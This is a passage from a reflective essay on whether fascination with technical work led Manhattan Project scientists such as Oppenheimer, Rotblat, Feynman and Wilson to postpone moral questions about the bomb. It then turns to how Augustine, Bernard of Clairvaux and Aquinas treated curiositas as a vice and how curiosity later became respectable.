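If fear of a German bomb had been the only motive, the work should have slowed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Oppenheimer told the board that it sped up. People were "still more frantic to have the job done", he said, because they wanted the bomb to be available if needed and finished before the war ended. The project's technical momentum could explain this, but so could the war in the Pacific, which was still killing people. There is also some evidence against the pull of the "technically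 sweet". Oppenheimer had proposed design changes that would have used the scarce material more efficiently, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, rejected them because they would have caused delay.

The second half of the rule, in which scientists argue after their success, fits less well. Some scientists were already arguing before the first test. A group of them had petitioned against using the bomb, so the government asked four physicists, including Oppenheimer, to comment on whether to use it. The four answered that being scientists gave them no special competence to decide the matter, and that they did not think a demonstration in a desert would impress anyone. At Los Alamos itself, Oppenheimer heard "very little talk about it", since everyone assumed the military would use the bombs if they were needed. Hiroshima came only three weeks after the first test, which left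 little time to argue about use. The widespread anxiety he remembered at the laboratory came towards the end of the war and grew after the bombing.

The hydrogen bomb is a further difficulty for the rule. According to Galison and Bernstein, the mere possibility of the weapon had led many prominent scientists to raise ethical questions by 1949, and some refused to work on it after Truman's announcement. Oppenheimer could reply that the design was not yet sweet. But he proposed the rule partly to explain why the argument of 1949 happened, so that argument cannot also count as evidence for it.

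### "Organic necessity"

More than eight years before the hearing, when he had no charge to answer, Oppenheimer told his colleagues that scientists could not have stopped. On 2 November 1945, soon after resigning as director, he spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, in a speech the laboratory has since reprinted as Oppenheimer (2023), *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He listed the motives people had given for joining the project. One was the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, which had faded as victory became certain. Some people joined out of curiosity and some out of a sense of adventure, "and rightly so" in both cases. Others thought the world should know what was possible and deal with it, or that the United States was the country least likely to turn the weapon into a disaster. He believed all of these were true. "But when you come right down to it", he said, they did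 the job because it was "an organic necessity", and "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

This is good evidence that he did not invent the idea for Gray's benefit, though the 1945 version is somewhat different. In 1945 he said scientists were driven by the belief that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power to control it. He said nothing about elegance. He told his audience that the bomb involved no revolutionary ideas and that none of them had learned very much from it "in a deep sense". The hydrogen bomb was similar, if the breakthrough of 1951 was an invention and not a discovery. Neither weapon, then, is a clear case of scientists who wanted too badly to know something. When he spoke of sweetness in 1954, he was describing a device that would work, and its appeal made scientists want to build it.

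He was also less fatalistic in 1945 than the quotation suggests. In the same speech he proposed, among other things, an international arrangement under which nobody would make atomic bombs. He ended by reminding the scientists that "we are men, too", and that the value of science depends on their bonds with other people. He also warned that "what people say of their motives is not adequate". His listeners had built the bomb and were worried about it, so the idea that they could not have done otherwise may have comforted them, and perhaps him.

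Oppenheimer returned to the excitement of discovery in a television interview with the journalist Edward R. Murrow, which CBS filmed in December 1954, eight months after the hearing (CBS's *A conversation with J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) is a longer cut). In the broadcast version, CBS's *Edward R. Murrow Interviews Robert Oppenheimer* (1955), Murrow asks whether scientists are reluctant to work for the government. Oppenheimer doesn't think so, but he says that a scientist "excited by, and interested in a new discovery" may reasonably doubt whether to take up the applied work the government would want. Here excitement draws a scientist away from government work, including weapons. The remark suggests that what scientists do depends on which problem interests them, and it doesn't support the idea that a fascinated scientist will build whatever is technically sweet.

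Murrow also asked Oppenheimer whether what he was finding out ever frightened him. Oppenheimer answered that it did only rarely, when he had an idea, and recalled the physicist James Franck saying that he could tell a new thought was important only by the terror it gave him. Later, on secrecy, Oppenheimer said that there are no secrets about nature, only about the thoughts and intentions of men, and that these are sometimes secret because a man "doesn't like to know what he's up to". If that is true of people in general, his own account of why he changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb in 1951 is weaker evidence than its frankness makes it seem, though he was not speaking of the bomb here.

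## Did other bomb scientists feel the same pull?

Some of them did, and they said so outside any security hearing. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the atomic bomb project early, reported that curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying. Richard Feynman and Robert Wilson remembered being so absorbed in the work that they did not reconsider it when Germany surrendered. Most of this testimony describes scientists putting off questions about the work. There is less evidence that fascination overrode fears they admitted to or lowered their estimate of the danger, and most of the witnesses were recalling events from thirty or more years earlier.

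### Why Rotblat's colleagues stayed

Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German atomic bomb and thought that an Allied one would deter Hitler from using it. He explained why he left in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944, at dinner in the house where Rotblat was living, General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. But he decided to leave only when he learned, late in 1944, that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb. He asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that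 the Germans would fail.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of the Germans, and he wondered why they did not leave too. The most common reason they gave was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", a strong urge to find out whether the theoretical predictions would come true. These scientists thought they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the test in the New Mexico desert, which is almost exactly the rule Oppenheimer described in 1954. Others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, because they accepted that the bomb would save American lives. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers, so fear, not curiosity, overrode their judgment.

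Rotblat gave no numbers when he described curiosity as a motive, and he was speaking only of scientists "with a social conscience", whom he called a minority. He said the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Curiosity was therefore the most common reason only among scientists who felt they needed a reason.

It also matters when he heard these reasons. Once he had said he was leaving, he could not discuss it with anybody. According to a writer in The New York Review of Books who had talked to him, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was going. So he relied on earlier conversations and "much later ones". The earlier ones took place while Germany was still fighting, more than half a year before the test, so most of what he knew about why people stayed to the end probably came from the later ones.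 By then his colleagues had spent years settling on an answer, and a scientist might find it easier to admit to curiosity than to concern about his next job. Oppenheimer had told them in 1945 that people who joined out of curiosity had been right to do so.

### "You just stop"

Feynman was in his twenties at Los Alamos, where he came to run the group that did the bomb calculations on IBM business machines. In a 1975 talk, published as *Los Alamos From Below*, he described the parties after the first test. He was sitting on the end of a jeep beating drums when he noticed Wilson moping. Wilson told him they had made a terrible thing, and Feynman objected that Wilson had got him into it. Feynman explained that they had started for a good reason, then the hard work became pleasurable and exciting, "And you stop thinking, you know; you just stop." He was harsher on himself in a BBC interview broadcast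 in 1981. He said he had acted immorally by forgetting why he had started, and so had not thought to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

This is a slightly odd case of postponement, because Feynman had asked the question at the start and had a good answer, but didn't notice when that answer stopped applying. He had more or less followed the obvious remedy, which is to ask about the danger before starting. He also needed something to make him ask again, such as a rule that everyone would reconsider if the Germans dropped out.

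Wilson, who headed the research division, said much the same in *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary made around 1980 whose transcript is in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated. Leaving "simply was not in the air", he said, and they had carried on like automatons. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother and also a physicist on the project, remembered that nobody slowed down "one little bit" after the surrender. He said they kept going because the machinery had caught them in its trap and they were "anxious to get this thing to go", not because they understood what the bomb would mean for the war against Japan.

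Exhausted people with a deadline often fail to ask large questions about their work, even when it doesn't fascinate them. The film's narrator says that Los Alamos moved to six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned that the German bomb effort had failed. Wilson remembered working almost every night until he was ready to drop, and then coming back at weekends.

Wilson also said that he knew of nobody who left or suggested leaving at the time, though he allowed that there might have been someone. Rotblat had left a few months earlier, but the head of intelligence at Los Alamos had insisted that he tell nobody why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. One reason the scientists didn't talk about leaving, then, is that the security staff had kept the only example quiet. That secrecy would have kept a less curious group just as ignorant of it.

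Another of Wilson's memories doesn't fit the picture of the scientists as automatons. He organised a meeting at Los Alamos on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization" ("the gadget" was the laboratory's word for the bomb). Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it but came anyway, along with perhaps 30 to 50 others. They discussed whether to continue and whether their work was morally wrong. Oppenheimer argued that the world should know atomic bombs were possible while it was setting up the United Nations, and that keeping the bomb secret would be worse. Wilson said everyone agreed, and they decided to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could.

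So at least some of the scientists did ask the question while they could still have stopped. The argument that persuaded them was not silly, but it favored continuing the work they were already doing. It also came from their director, who was unwilling to engage with Wilson on the moral implications of the bomb, according to the summary of the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Nobody knows whether the scientists would have accepted an equally good argument for stopping.

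Feynman's talk also contains the clearest example of somebody at Los Alamos absorbed in a technical problem for its own sake, and it slowed work on the bomb. Stanley Frankel, who had worked out how to do the calculations on the IBM machines, caught what Feynman called the "computer disease". He spent his time getting a machine to print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, while nobody supervised the bomb calculations. The group solved three problems in nine months. Feynman took over and got permission to tell the young technicians what their calculations were for, and they solved nine problems in the next three months. They were excited to learn that they were fighting a war. They also understood the numbers for the first time and began to invent better methods, so curiosity probably helped.

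### Von Neumann's reported remark

The best-known possible example of a bomb scientist overriding his own worries comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the design of the bomb and then on early computers. He supposedly said that he and his colleagues were creating "a monster", but that scientists would be acting unethically if they held back from anything within their power, "no matter what terrible consequences it may have". If he said this, he admitted the danger and meant to carry on regardless.

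This remark comes from von Neumann's wife, Klára, who remembered it from a night in early 1945; he did not write it down. According to Robinson (2021), in *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*, she wrote her unfinished memoir after his death in 1957, at least twelve years after the conversation, and she died in 1963. The historian George Dyson printed the remark in *Turing's Cathedral* with the qualifier "in Klári's account", as the extract in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes* shows. According to *Women Needed*, a Scientific American podcast episode about her, the memoir is remarkably candid about her failed marriages and her emigration, but the surviving drafts that the podcast's makers saw leave out her father's suicide. The omission suggests that she chose what to tell, but not that she made things up.

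Later writers have been less careful. Benjamín Labatut has von Neumann make the remark in his novel *The MANIAC*, as Nautilus notes. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, then quoted it from the novel as von Neumann's own words and placed it in a postwar quarrel with Einstein.

Even if Klára remembered the remark perfectly, it is weak evidence that fascination overrode von Neumann's judgment. George Dyson thought that von Neumann's worries that night were less about nuclear weapons than about the growing power of machines. More importantly, von Neumann spoke of a duty and didn't mention any attraction to the work. Somebody who believed that scientists must do whatever is feasible would keep going even if the work bored him, because he would judge it right to continue.

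Von Neumann's own writing is milder. In September 1943, the day after he arrived at Los Alamos, he wrote to Klára that the project was worth thinking about, "although one should probably not sell one's soul to it". The letter is included in *Los Alamos*, a web page of extracts from George Dyson's book. Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove* quotes the line "For progress there is no cure" from his 1955 essay in Fortune magazine. He argued that the techniques that create the dangers are themselves useful, or closely related to useful ones, so any attempt to find automatically safe channels for progress would end in frustration. This is a claim about what people can prevent, and someone could accept it with regret.

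Feynman gave yet another account of von Neumann, who told him on their Sunday walks that "you don't have to be responsible for the world that you're in". Feynman said this advice gave him a powerful sense of social irresponsibility and made him a very happy man. The advice is hard to reconcile with a duty to do whatever is feasible, although either idea would excuse a scientist from weighing the consequences.

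### Did the work make the danger look smaller?

The physicist Freeman Dyson, George's father, spoke of "the glitter of nuclear weapons" at the end of *The Day after Trinity*, the second part of the same film. He had felt it himself, and called it irresistible "if you come to them as a scientist". He described the feeling of having the energy of the stars in your hands and making it lift a million tons of rock into the sky, rather than a desire to know something. He said this feeling gives people an illusion of unlimited power and is partly responsible for "all our troubles".

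Of the physicists, Dyson comes closest to describing distorted judgment, since people who overrate their power over a weapon will probably underrate its danger. But he gave no example of anyone who misjudged a risk for that reason. His testimony is useful mainly because fear of Hitler cannot explain the pull he described. Dyson was not at Los Alamos during the war, and in the late 1950s he worked on a plan to propel a spaceship with nuclear explosions.

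Ted Taylor, the bomb designer who led the spaceship project, also worked in peacetime. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he talked about the team feeling of developing the hydrogen bomb and about the "weaponeers" who drove the work forward. He began to grasp the consequences of his bombs only later, while working for the Defense Department, and came to support abolishing nuclear weapons. This is another case of postponement, and the company of the team seems to have contributed a good deal to it.

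In the late 1980s the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied weapons scientists at Livermore, the second American laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, and described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had no security clearance and could not watch them at work, so he lived in the town, interviewed them and joined in their social life. They had varied politics, and many went to church. They had considered the moral question and believed that the weapons existed to deter war, so building them helped to ensure that nobody would use them. Some thought it more ethical to design nuclear weapons than conventional ones, which armies actually fire at people. Gusterson argued that scientists absorbed this outlook at the laboratory, and that nuclear tests worked rather like initiation rituals. A successful test raised a designer's standing and gave the scientists a sense that they had mastered the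 weapons.

A sense of mastery sounds like Dyson's illusion of power. But many people who have never seen a nuclear test believe in deterrence. Gusterson also studied local anti-nuclear protesters, and argued that they had learned to fear the weapons much as the scientists had learned to be confident about them. His fieldwork shows that a community shapes how dangerous its members think something is, but it can't show which community misjudged the danger.

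Carol Cohn's evidence is more direct because she described changes in herself. Cohn, a feminist scholar alarmed by how experts talked about nuclear war, spent a year in the mid-1980s among civilian defence analysts at a university centre, which she described in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). The analysts used jargon in which dead civilians were "collateral damage", and she was surprised to find it fun to speak. The words were quick and clever, and using them made her feel like an insider. The more fluent she became, the less nuclear war frightened her. She also found it harder to raise her original concerns, because the jargon had no real word for peace and the analysts thought her ignorant when she used ordinary English. While following an argument about which country would be worse off after a nuclear strike, she was shocked to realise that the comparison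 was based on surviving warheads and ignored the people.

Cohn gives something like the before-and-after comparison needed to show that technical pleasure distorts judgment, and she had started out determined to resist. But she was one person, and losing her fear of nuclear war is not quite the same as thinking it less likely. Her pleasure also came from mastering a way of talking rather than building anything. Her experience shows only that enjoying technical mastery can change what a person notices, and this may or may not happen to weapons designers in the same way.

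### Other reasons for carrying on

Most of these people started because they feared a Nazi bomb. Wilson thought a German victory could have meant "a thousand years" of dark ages. That reason was gone by the end of 1944, so the months between then and the test in July 1945 are the best place to look for the pull of the work itself. Witnesses disagree about what drove people in those months. Frank Oppenheimer said the war with Japan was not what kept them going, but some of Rotblat's colleagues said it was. Stanislaw Ulam's wife, Françoise, had mixed feelings about the test but wanted it to succeed because it would help end the war.

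They also liked each other. The average age at Los Alamos was 29, and there were two dance bands and many parties. Freeman Dyson later got to know many of the younger scientists, and for them Los Alamos had been "the most marvelous time of their lives". Someone who stayed until July 1945 because her friends were there and leaving would have let them down might well remember her reason decades later as excitement about the work.

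The witnesses are not a fair sample either. By 1944 Los Alamos was a town of 6,000 people, and the people whose memories circulate are mostly eloquent physicists who became famous or later had regrets. Dyson recalled that many Los Alamos veterans were very angry when Oppenheimer said after the war that physicists had "known sin". They thought they had done an honest piece of technical work to win the war and were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons.

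Their memories may also have shifted. Feynman remembered Wilson being gloomy just after the test in July 1945, and concluded that Wilson was the only one still thinking at that moment. Wilson's wife, Jane, remembered him being very depressed after the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. He could have been miserable both times. But if Feynman confused the two occasions, Wilson was reacting to the deaths of tens of thousands of people, as many of his colleagues did, and the story is much weaker evidence of who had kept thinking while the bomb was only a technical problem.

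Rotblat, who did leave the Manhattan Project, did not claim to be better at resisting temptation. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose, because "our concepts of morality seem to get thrown overboard once military action starts". He blamed war, and thought the main thing was to prevent another one.

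## Why did medieval writers count curiosity as a vice?

Rotblat's colleagues gave scientific curiosity as a respectable reason for staying on the bomb project, but a medieval monk would have heard them admitting to a fault. Christian writers from Augustine, around 400, to Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, held that people can go wrong in wanting knowledge just as they can in wanting food. They called this fault *curiositas*. The term is narrower than the English "curiosity", and someone full of questions need not have the fault. They disagreed about how much ordinary inquiry it covered. Augustine counted the study of nature as an example, and Aquinas mostly did not.

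### The busybody and the donkey

Greek and Roman writers also complained about curiosity, but mostly about prying. Around AD 100, the Greek essayist Plutarch wrote an essay on busybodies, still known by the Latin title *De curiositate*. He defines curiosity as a desire to learn other people's troubles. He argues that busybodies must be after bad news, because they want to find out what is hidden and nobody hides good news. Plutarch admits that doctors do good by asking intimate questions, but he thinks anyone would drive away a doctor who went uninvited from house to house asking about abscesses. He advises busybodies to look into their own troubles instead, since they will find plenty.

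The Latin noun *curiositas* was very rare until Apuleius used it in *The Golden Ass*, a comic novel of the second century. Its hero, Lucius, longs to see magic. When a family friend warns him that his hostess is a witch, he hurries back to her house to see for himself. He tries to turn himself into a bird with an ointment, but gets the wrong jar and becomes a donkey. In a story within the novel, Psyche likewise loses her husband when she lights a lamp to see his face, which he has forbidden her to do. Lucius is a clear case of what the opening section called overriding, because he does not dispute the danger but goes anyway.

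### Augustine and the "lust of the eyes"

Augustine, who went to school in Apuleius's home town in North Africa, extended the complaint from gossip and magic to knowledge in general. The tenth book of his *Confessions* lists the things that still tempt him as a bishop. One is "the lust of the eyes", a phrase he takes from the First Letter of John. He says the eyes stand for every kind of finding out because people use "see" for the other senses too. They say "see how it sounds" and "see how hard it is", but nobody says "listen how it glows".

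He then separates this lust from the ordinary pleasures of the senses. People seeking pleasure look for what is beautiful, melodious or soft, but curious people will also seek the opposite, to find out what it is like. His example is that people run to look at a mangled corpse and turn pale, though they would be afraid to see one in a dream. Since they do not enjoy the sight, he concludes that a passion for experiencing and knowing draws them to it.

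People's urge to look at a corpse is good evidence that such an appetite exists, but it does not show that the appetite is bad. Augustine's list of what it leads to shows why he thought it was. The list includes freakish shows in the theatre, magic, and demands that God perform miracles merely to see whether he will. It also includes research into the hidden workings of nature, which he calls "beside our end" because people who do it "desire nothing but to know". Years earlier, he had written that he wanted to know God and the soul, and nothing else. If human life is for knowing God and the soul, then knowing how the stars move is worth something only when it leads to that knowledge.

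Augustine's own lapses are much smaller. He no longer goes to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but if he rides past a chase in the fields, it distracts him even if he doesn't turn his horse to follow. At home, a lizard catching flies or a spider wrapping them up can hold his attention. He puts up with idle stories out of politeness, but soon listens willingly. Watching the spider leads him to praise its Creator, though he admits that this was not why he started looking. He complains that such things fill his mind and interrupt his prayers.

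Elsewhere in the *Confessions*, Augustine describes how curiosity did more serious harm to his friend Alypius, who hated the gladiator shows. Alypius let some companions drag him to one and kept his eyes shut until a fighter fell and the crowd roared. Then he looked, and afterward he went back eagerly and took others with him. He had firmly resolved not to watch, but being in the arena made that resolution hard to keep.

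### Bernard of Clairvaux and the first step of pride

Bernard, a twelfth-century Cistercian abbot, was concerned with what curiosity does to the curious person. His *Degrees of Humility* describes twelve steps by which a monk sinks into pride, and curiosity is the first. A monk has to climb back up the same steps in reverse, so it is also the last fault he gets rid of. Its first signs are that a monk who used to seem sensible stares about him, thrusts his head forward and pricks up his ears. Bernard's explanation is close to Plutarch's. The monk has stopped examining himself, so he has attention to spare for everybody else. Bernard allows two good reasons for looking up, to ask for help and to give it.

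Bernard's other examples, Eve and Satan, both misjudge a risk. He imagines Eve protesting that she is only looking at the forbidden tree, and that God forbade eating from it. Bernard grants that looking may be no offence, but says it gives her an opportunity and a reason to offend. While she is distracted, the serpent creeps in, assures her that she won't die, and sharpens her curiosity. Her fear shrinks as her appetite grows, which the opening section called distortion.

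In Bernard's account, Satan peers into the heights above him and decides to set up a throne there. He reasons that he will be safe because God is good and so will not destroy something he made. Bernard replies that a good God can also be just, and that Satan knows only God's kindness because he has never seen God punish anybody. Satan takes the absence of punishment so far as proof that none will come.

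These stories show that Bernard, writing in the twelfth century, thought people who let themselves look at something forbidden tend to come to believe it is safe. They are weak evidence about how people behave, because Bernard made up the speeches. They also don't isolate curiosity, since ambition contributed at least as much to Satan's bad estimate, and a serpent lied to Eve.

Bernard's best-known remarks on curiosity are in the 36th of his sermons on the Song of Songs, which Bernard of Clairvaux and Eales's *Cantica Canticorum* (1895) gives in English. He lists five motives for seeking knowledge:

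- Some people want to know only for the sake of knowing, which is curiosity.
- Some want other people to know that they know, which is vanity.
- Some want to sell what they know for money or honours, which is a shameful trade.
- Some want to do other people good, which is charity.
- Some want to improve themselves, which is prudence.

Bernard says that only the last two groups do not misuse knowledge. *Doctor Mellifluus* (1953), a papal letter for the eighth centenary of his death, quotes the list to show that he had nothing against learning as such. In the same passage, Bernard tells his monks to think about the order in which they learn things and to start with whatever matters most for salvation.

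Few people would dispute Bernard's criticism of vanity and greed as motives for learning. But he also condemns learning for its own sake, which many modern universities would rank as the best motive. By his standard, a chemist who wanted to cure a disease would have a good motive, but the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos out of curiosity would not, whatever the bomb's effects.

The list is hard to apply, though, because most people have several motives at once and nobody else can see them. The chemist probably also likes chemistry and earns a salary. Bernard does not say how pure a motive has to be.

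### Aquinas on wanting knowledge well

Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar, still considered motive but added tests that depend less on knowing a person's private intentions. They appear in his *Summa Theologiae*, a theology textbook written as short debates in which he answers objections to his own views. In one part of the book, Question 166, *Of Studiousness*, discusses a virtue, and Question 167, *Of Curiosity*, discusses the vice opposed to it.

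The opposing virtue is *studiositas*, a well-directed and measured desire to know. Aquinas files it under temperance, the virtue that restrains natural appetites. He follows Aristotle in holding that the soul naturally wants to know things, and he thinks this desire needs restraint just as the body's desires for food and sex do. Although knowledge is the business of the intellect, Aquinas thinks temperance applies because wanting to use your mind on the right things is a matter of moral character, while judging correctly depends on intellectual virtues. So somebody could reason superbly and still have *curiositas*, by reasoning about the wrong thing.

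Unlike temperance about food, *studiositas* requires people to push themselves as well as hold themselves back, because the soul wants to know but the body dislikes the effort of finding out. People who never bother to learn anything therefore lack the virtue, as do people who cannot stop. Aquinas says the virtue gets its name from the pushing, but he thinks the restraint is more essential, because the desire to know is directly about knowledge, while the effort is only an obstacle on the way.

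#### The four disorders

Aquinas does not think that there is anything wrong with knowing things. Knowledge of the truth is good in itself, he says, and bad only through something that accompanies it, as when people become proud of what they know or use it to do wrong. The *desire* for knowledge is different, because it can be bad in its own right. It is plainly bad when people study in order to feel superior, or in order to sin. And even without any such purpose, Aquinas thinks it can be disordered in four ways:

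1. *Neglecting a duty.* A less useful study draws people away from one that they have an obligation to pursue. Aquinas quotes Jerome, a contemporary of Augustine, who complained of priests abandoning the gospels to read stage plays and sing pastoral love songs.
2. *Learning from a forbidden teacher.* His example is people who ask demons about the future.
3. *Forgetting the purpose.* People want to know the truth about created things without directing that knowledge to its proper end, which for Aquinas is the knowledge of God.
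4. *Going beyond one's ability.* People try to find out what is too hard for them, and so easily fall into error.

He then asks whether the vice extends to what people learn through their senses, and here he differs from Augustine. He repeats the story about the hare and agrees that it is a fault to let such a sight distract you from useful thought. It is also a fault to look at things for a harmful purpose, such as prying into the neighbours' lives to speak ill of them. But he says observing the world is virtuous when people do it to stay alive or to understand the truth. He even praises people who examine their neighbours' behaviour to learn from a good example or correct somebody.

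#### An objection and two replies

The first objection Aquinas considers is that curiosity about intellectual matters cannot be a vice. Aristotle taught that a virtue lies between too much and too little, but that things good by nature have no "too much". Knowing the truth is good by nature because it perfects the human mind, so nobody can want it to excess.

Aquinas replies that the highest human good is to know the highest truth perfectly, not just any truth. People can therefore go wrong in wanting to know a particular truth if they do not direct that desire towards God. This is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who does not share his view of the highest good. He is more persuasive when he answers the next objection, that knowledge comes from God and makes people more like him. He grants that knowledge is good in itself, but says that "even the desire for good should be regulated".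 Food is good too, and people still overeat. This argument does not depend on theology, though it leaves open what the right amount of knowledge is. The four disorders suggest that he did not think of it as an amount, since none of them consists in knowing too much.

#### A test case from Los Alamos

Feynman's story of Stanley Frankel, who neglected the bomb calculations to print a table of arctangents, is a good subject for these tests.

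By Aquinas's first test, Frankel's desire to know was disordered. He was in charge of the calculations, and the laboratory already had a table of arctangents, so a less useful study had drawn him away from a more useful one that was his job. Supervising the calculations was probably tedious, so he may also have lacked the other half of *studiositas*, the willingness to take trouble. He passes most of the other tests. There is nothing wrong with knowing about arctangents, and as far as Feynman's story goes, Frankel was not trying to impress or harm anybody. He did not learn his mathematics from a forbidden source, and the problem was well within his powers. Feynman does not say whether he related arctangents to God. Failing one test does not show that Frankel had a settled vice, because Aquinas's tests apply to a single piece of study.

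The verdict takes Frankel's duty for granted, and that duty was to help build an atomic bomb. Feynman, who took over the calculations, worked hard at them and did not reconsider when Germany was defeated. He passes the test that Frankel fails, because the study that absorbed him was also the one assigned to him, unless he also had an obligation to look again at whether the work was justified. I think he did, and if so, postponing a question about danger is an example of Aquinas's first disorder. But that obligation needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from Aquinas's test.

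The test also does not cover a study that is *more* useful than the duty it displaces. Jackson Gravitt, writing for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, recalls finding as a new father that sitting down with a theology book could be the most selfish thing he did all day, when there were nappies to change. Theology is a serious study, especially for a Christian, but Gravitt thinks each moment has its own duty. He is stricter than Aquinas, whose wording compares one study with another and condemns only the less profitable one. A researcher who neglects a safety review to work on something that might cure a disease would probably say that her work is the more profitable study. The test then depends on an estimate of usefulness made by the person who is fascinated by the work.

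Aquinas knew that desire can distort what people believe. *Studiositas and Curiositas* (Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz, 2022) quotes his remark that "a man is ready to believe what he desires very much". But he was explaining why proud people overrate themselves. In his account of curiosity, he mentions error only when discussing people who attempt what is too hard for them. He does not say that fascination makes people misjudge what fascinates them.

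### How curiosity became respectable

In 1587 a German printer published the first book about Doctor Faust, a scholar who wants to search out everything in heaven and earth, signs a pact with a devil to do it, and ends in hell. His pact fits the second disorder Aquinas described, seeking knowledge from an unlawful source such as a demon. Within about 150 years, educated Europeans were mostly praising the same desire for knowledge.

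In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and statesman who campaigned for organised experimental science, answered churchmen who said that a desire for too much knowledge had caused the Fall of Man. He argued that Adam and Eve fell because they wanted to decide good and evil for themselves, and that knowledge of nature could not have been the cause, since Adam had named the animals before the Fall with God's approval. But Bacon also complained that people pursue learning out of "natural curiosity", for reputation, or for money, and seldom for the benefit of others. These motives are nearly the same as those Bernard listed. Bacon changed the charitable purpose, which for him included using science for "the relief of man's estate", that is, making human life less miserable.

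In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined curiosity as the desire to know why and how, and thought it distinguished humans from animals as much as reason did. He called it "a lust of the mind" whose lasting delight exceeds any pleasure of the body. Hobbes meant the phrase as praise, though it sounds like Augustine's. He also thought curiosity leads people towards God, because someone who keeps asking for the cause of each cause must eventually arrive at a first one.

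By 1739, David Hume could treat the love of truth as an ordinary passion and ask how it works. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he compared philosophy to hunting. Hunters enjoy the chase, but they would not get the same pleasure from shooting crows, which aren't worth eating. He also noticed that people can admire how well a city's fortifications serve their purpose even if they hate the inhabitants. This comes close to what Oppenheimer meant by technical sweetness, because they enjoy seeing a design fit its purpose without caring about the purpose.

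Historians explain the change differently. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, whose account Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz summarise, distinguishes three stages. The ancients were naively curious and wanted to know everything. Late medieval scholars were shy about their curiosity, even as they were discovering what the new sciences could do. In the modern age, researchers became conscious of their curiosity and cultivated it as a virtue. Blumenberg thought two things made the last stage possible. Protestants taught that people could not secure their own salvation, so people no longer had to put that effort first. People also stopped seeing nature as a message from a God who had arranged it for human benefit. Without providence to rely on, they had to look after themselves, and since that required finding out how the world works, curiosity came to seem prudent.

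Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz, who write as followers of Aquinas, accept much of this description and deplore the result. They think modern curiosity is no longer an interest in truth itself, only an enjoyment of knowing more and more. Some of their examples from university life do not support this, such as professors who take credit for their students' research and supervisors who collect payment for theses they barely read. These people do not seem to have an excessive desire to know things.

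The historian Peter Harrison gives Bacon a large part in the change in curiosity's reputation in seventeenth-century England. He finds that promoters of the new science either distanced themselves from curiosity or tried to raise its moral standing. He claims that, as a side effect of curiosity becoming respectable, people stopped judging inquiry by the inquirer's character and whether the subject was a proper one, as medieval writers had, and began judging it by its methods. If Harrison is right, the charge of vicious curiosity sounds strange today partly because scientists have a well-developed vocabulary for faulty methods and hardly any for faulty desires.

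### Did these writers oppose knowledge itself?

The science writer Philip Ball thinks Augustine and Aquinas scorned the material world, and that this attitude helped hold back modern science. Paul O'Grady defends Aquinas in *Epistemology and Wellbeing*. He points out that Aquinas took his philosophy largely from Aristotle, who was immensely curious about nature, and that Aquinas's teacher, Albert the Great, studied minerals, insects and plants. Aquinas also considered indifference to physical pleasure a vice, which would be odd if he despised the physical world.

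O'Grady is right about the text, since Aquinas calls studying the objects of the senses virtuous when people do it to understand them. The argument from Albert, who taught Aquinas, is weaker, because pupils do not always share their teachers' enthusiasms. O'Grady himself quotes a scholar who thinks Albert loved the details of things, while Aquinas was more struck by the fact that they exist.

Augustine is harder to defend, because he lists research into nature among the effects of a disease. Catholic philosophers still debate whether he condemned the unrestricted desire to know, partly because the Jesuit Bernard Lonergan, one of the best-known Catholic philosophers of the last century, praised that desire. Lonergan admired curiosity driven only by an unlimited wish to understand, which sounds like what Augustine condemned when he complained of people who "desire nothing but to know".

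Augustine's defenders reply that he objected to people's motives for seeking knowledge, not to how much of it they wanted. They have good evidence. In another work he says that curious and studious people both have a strong desire to know, but that the curious ask about things that do not concern them. In the *Confessions* he condemns demanding a sign from God as an experiment, but not praying for somebody's salvation. However, his view of secular learning grew harsher with age. As a new convert he argued that the liberal arts could lead to divine wisdom. Late in life he regretted saying so, because many holy people know nothing of these arts and many who know them are not holy.

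The two sides may be closer than they sound. Lonergan thought that only God could satisfy an unlimited desire to understand, so for him the widest possible curiosity already has the purpose that Augustine required. If so, Augustine need not have objected to somebody who wanted to know everything for that reason. But he would have said that a scientist who wants to know everything and has no interest in God has *curiositas*, and Bernard of Clairvaux would have agreed, unless the scientist meant to do somebody good.

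### Which of the tests need belief in God

Aquinas's third disorder depends on belief in God, because it consists in not directing knowledge of created things to the knowledge of God. So does Augustine's complaint that research into nature falls outside the purpose of human life. One could replace God with another purpose, such as human welfare, but an atheist and a Christian would then be using different tests for the vice they both call curiosity.

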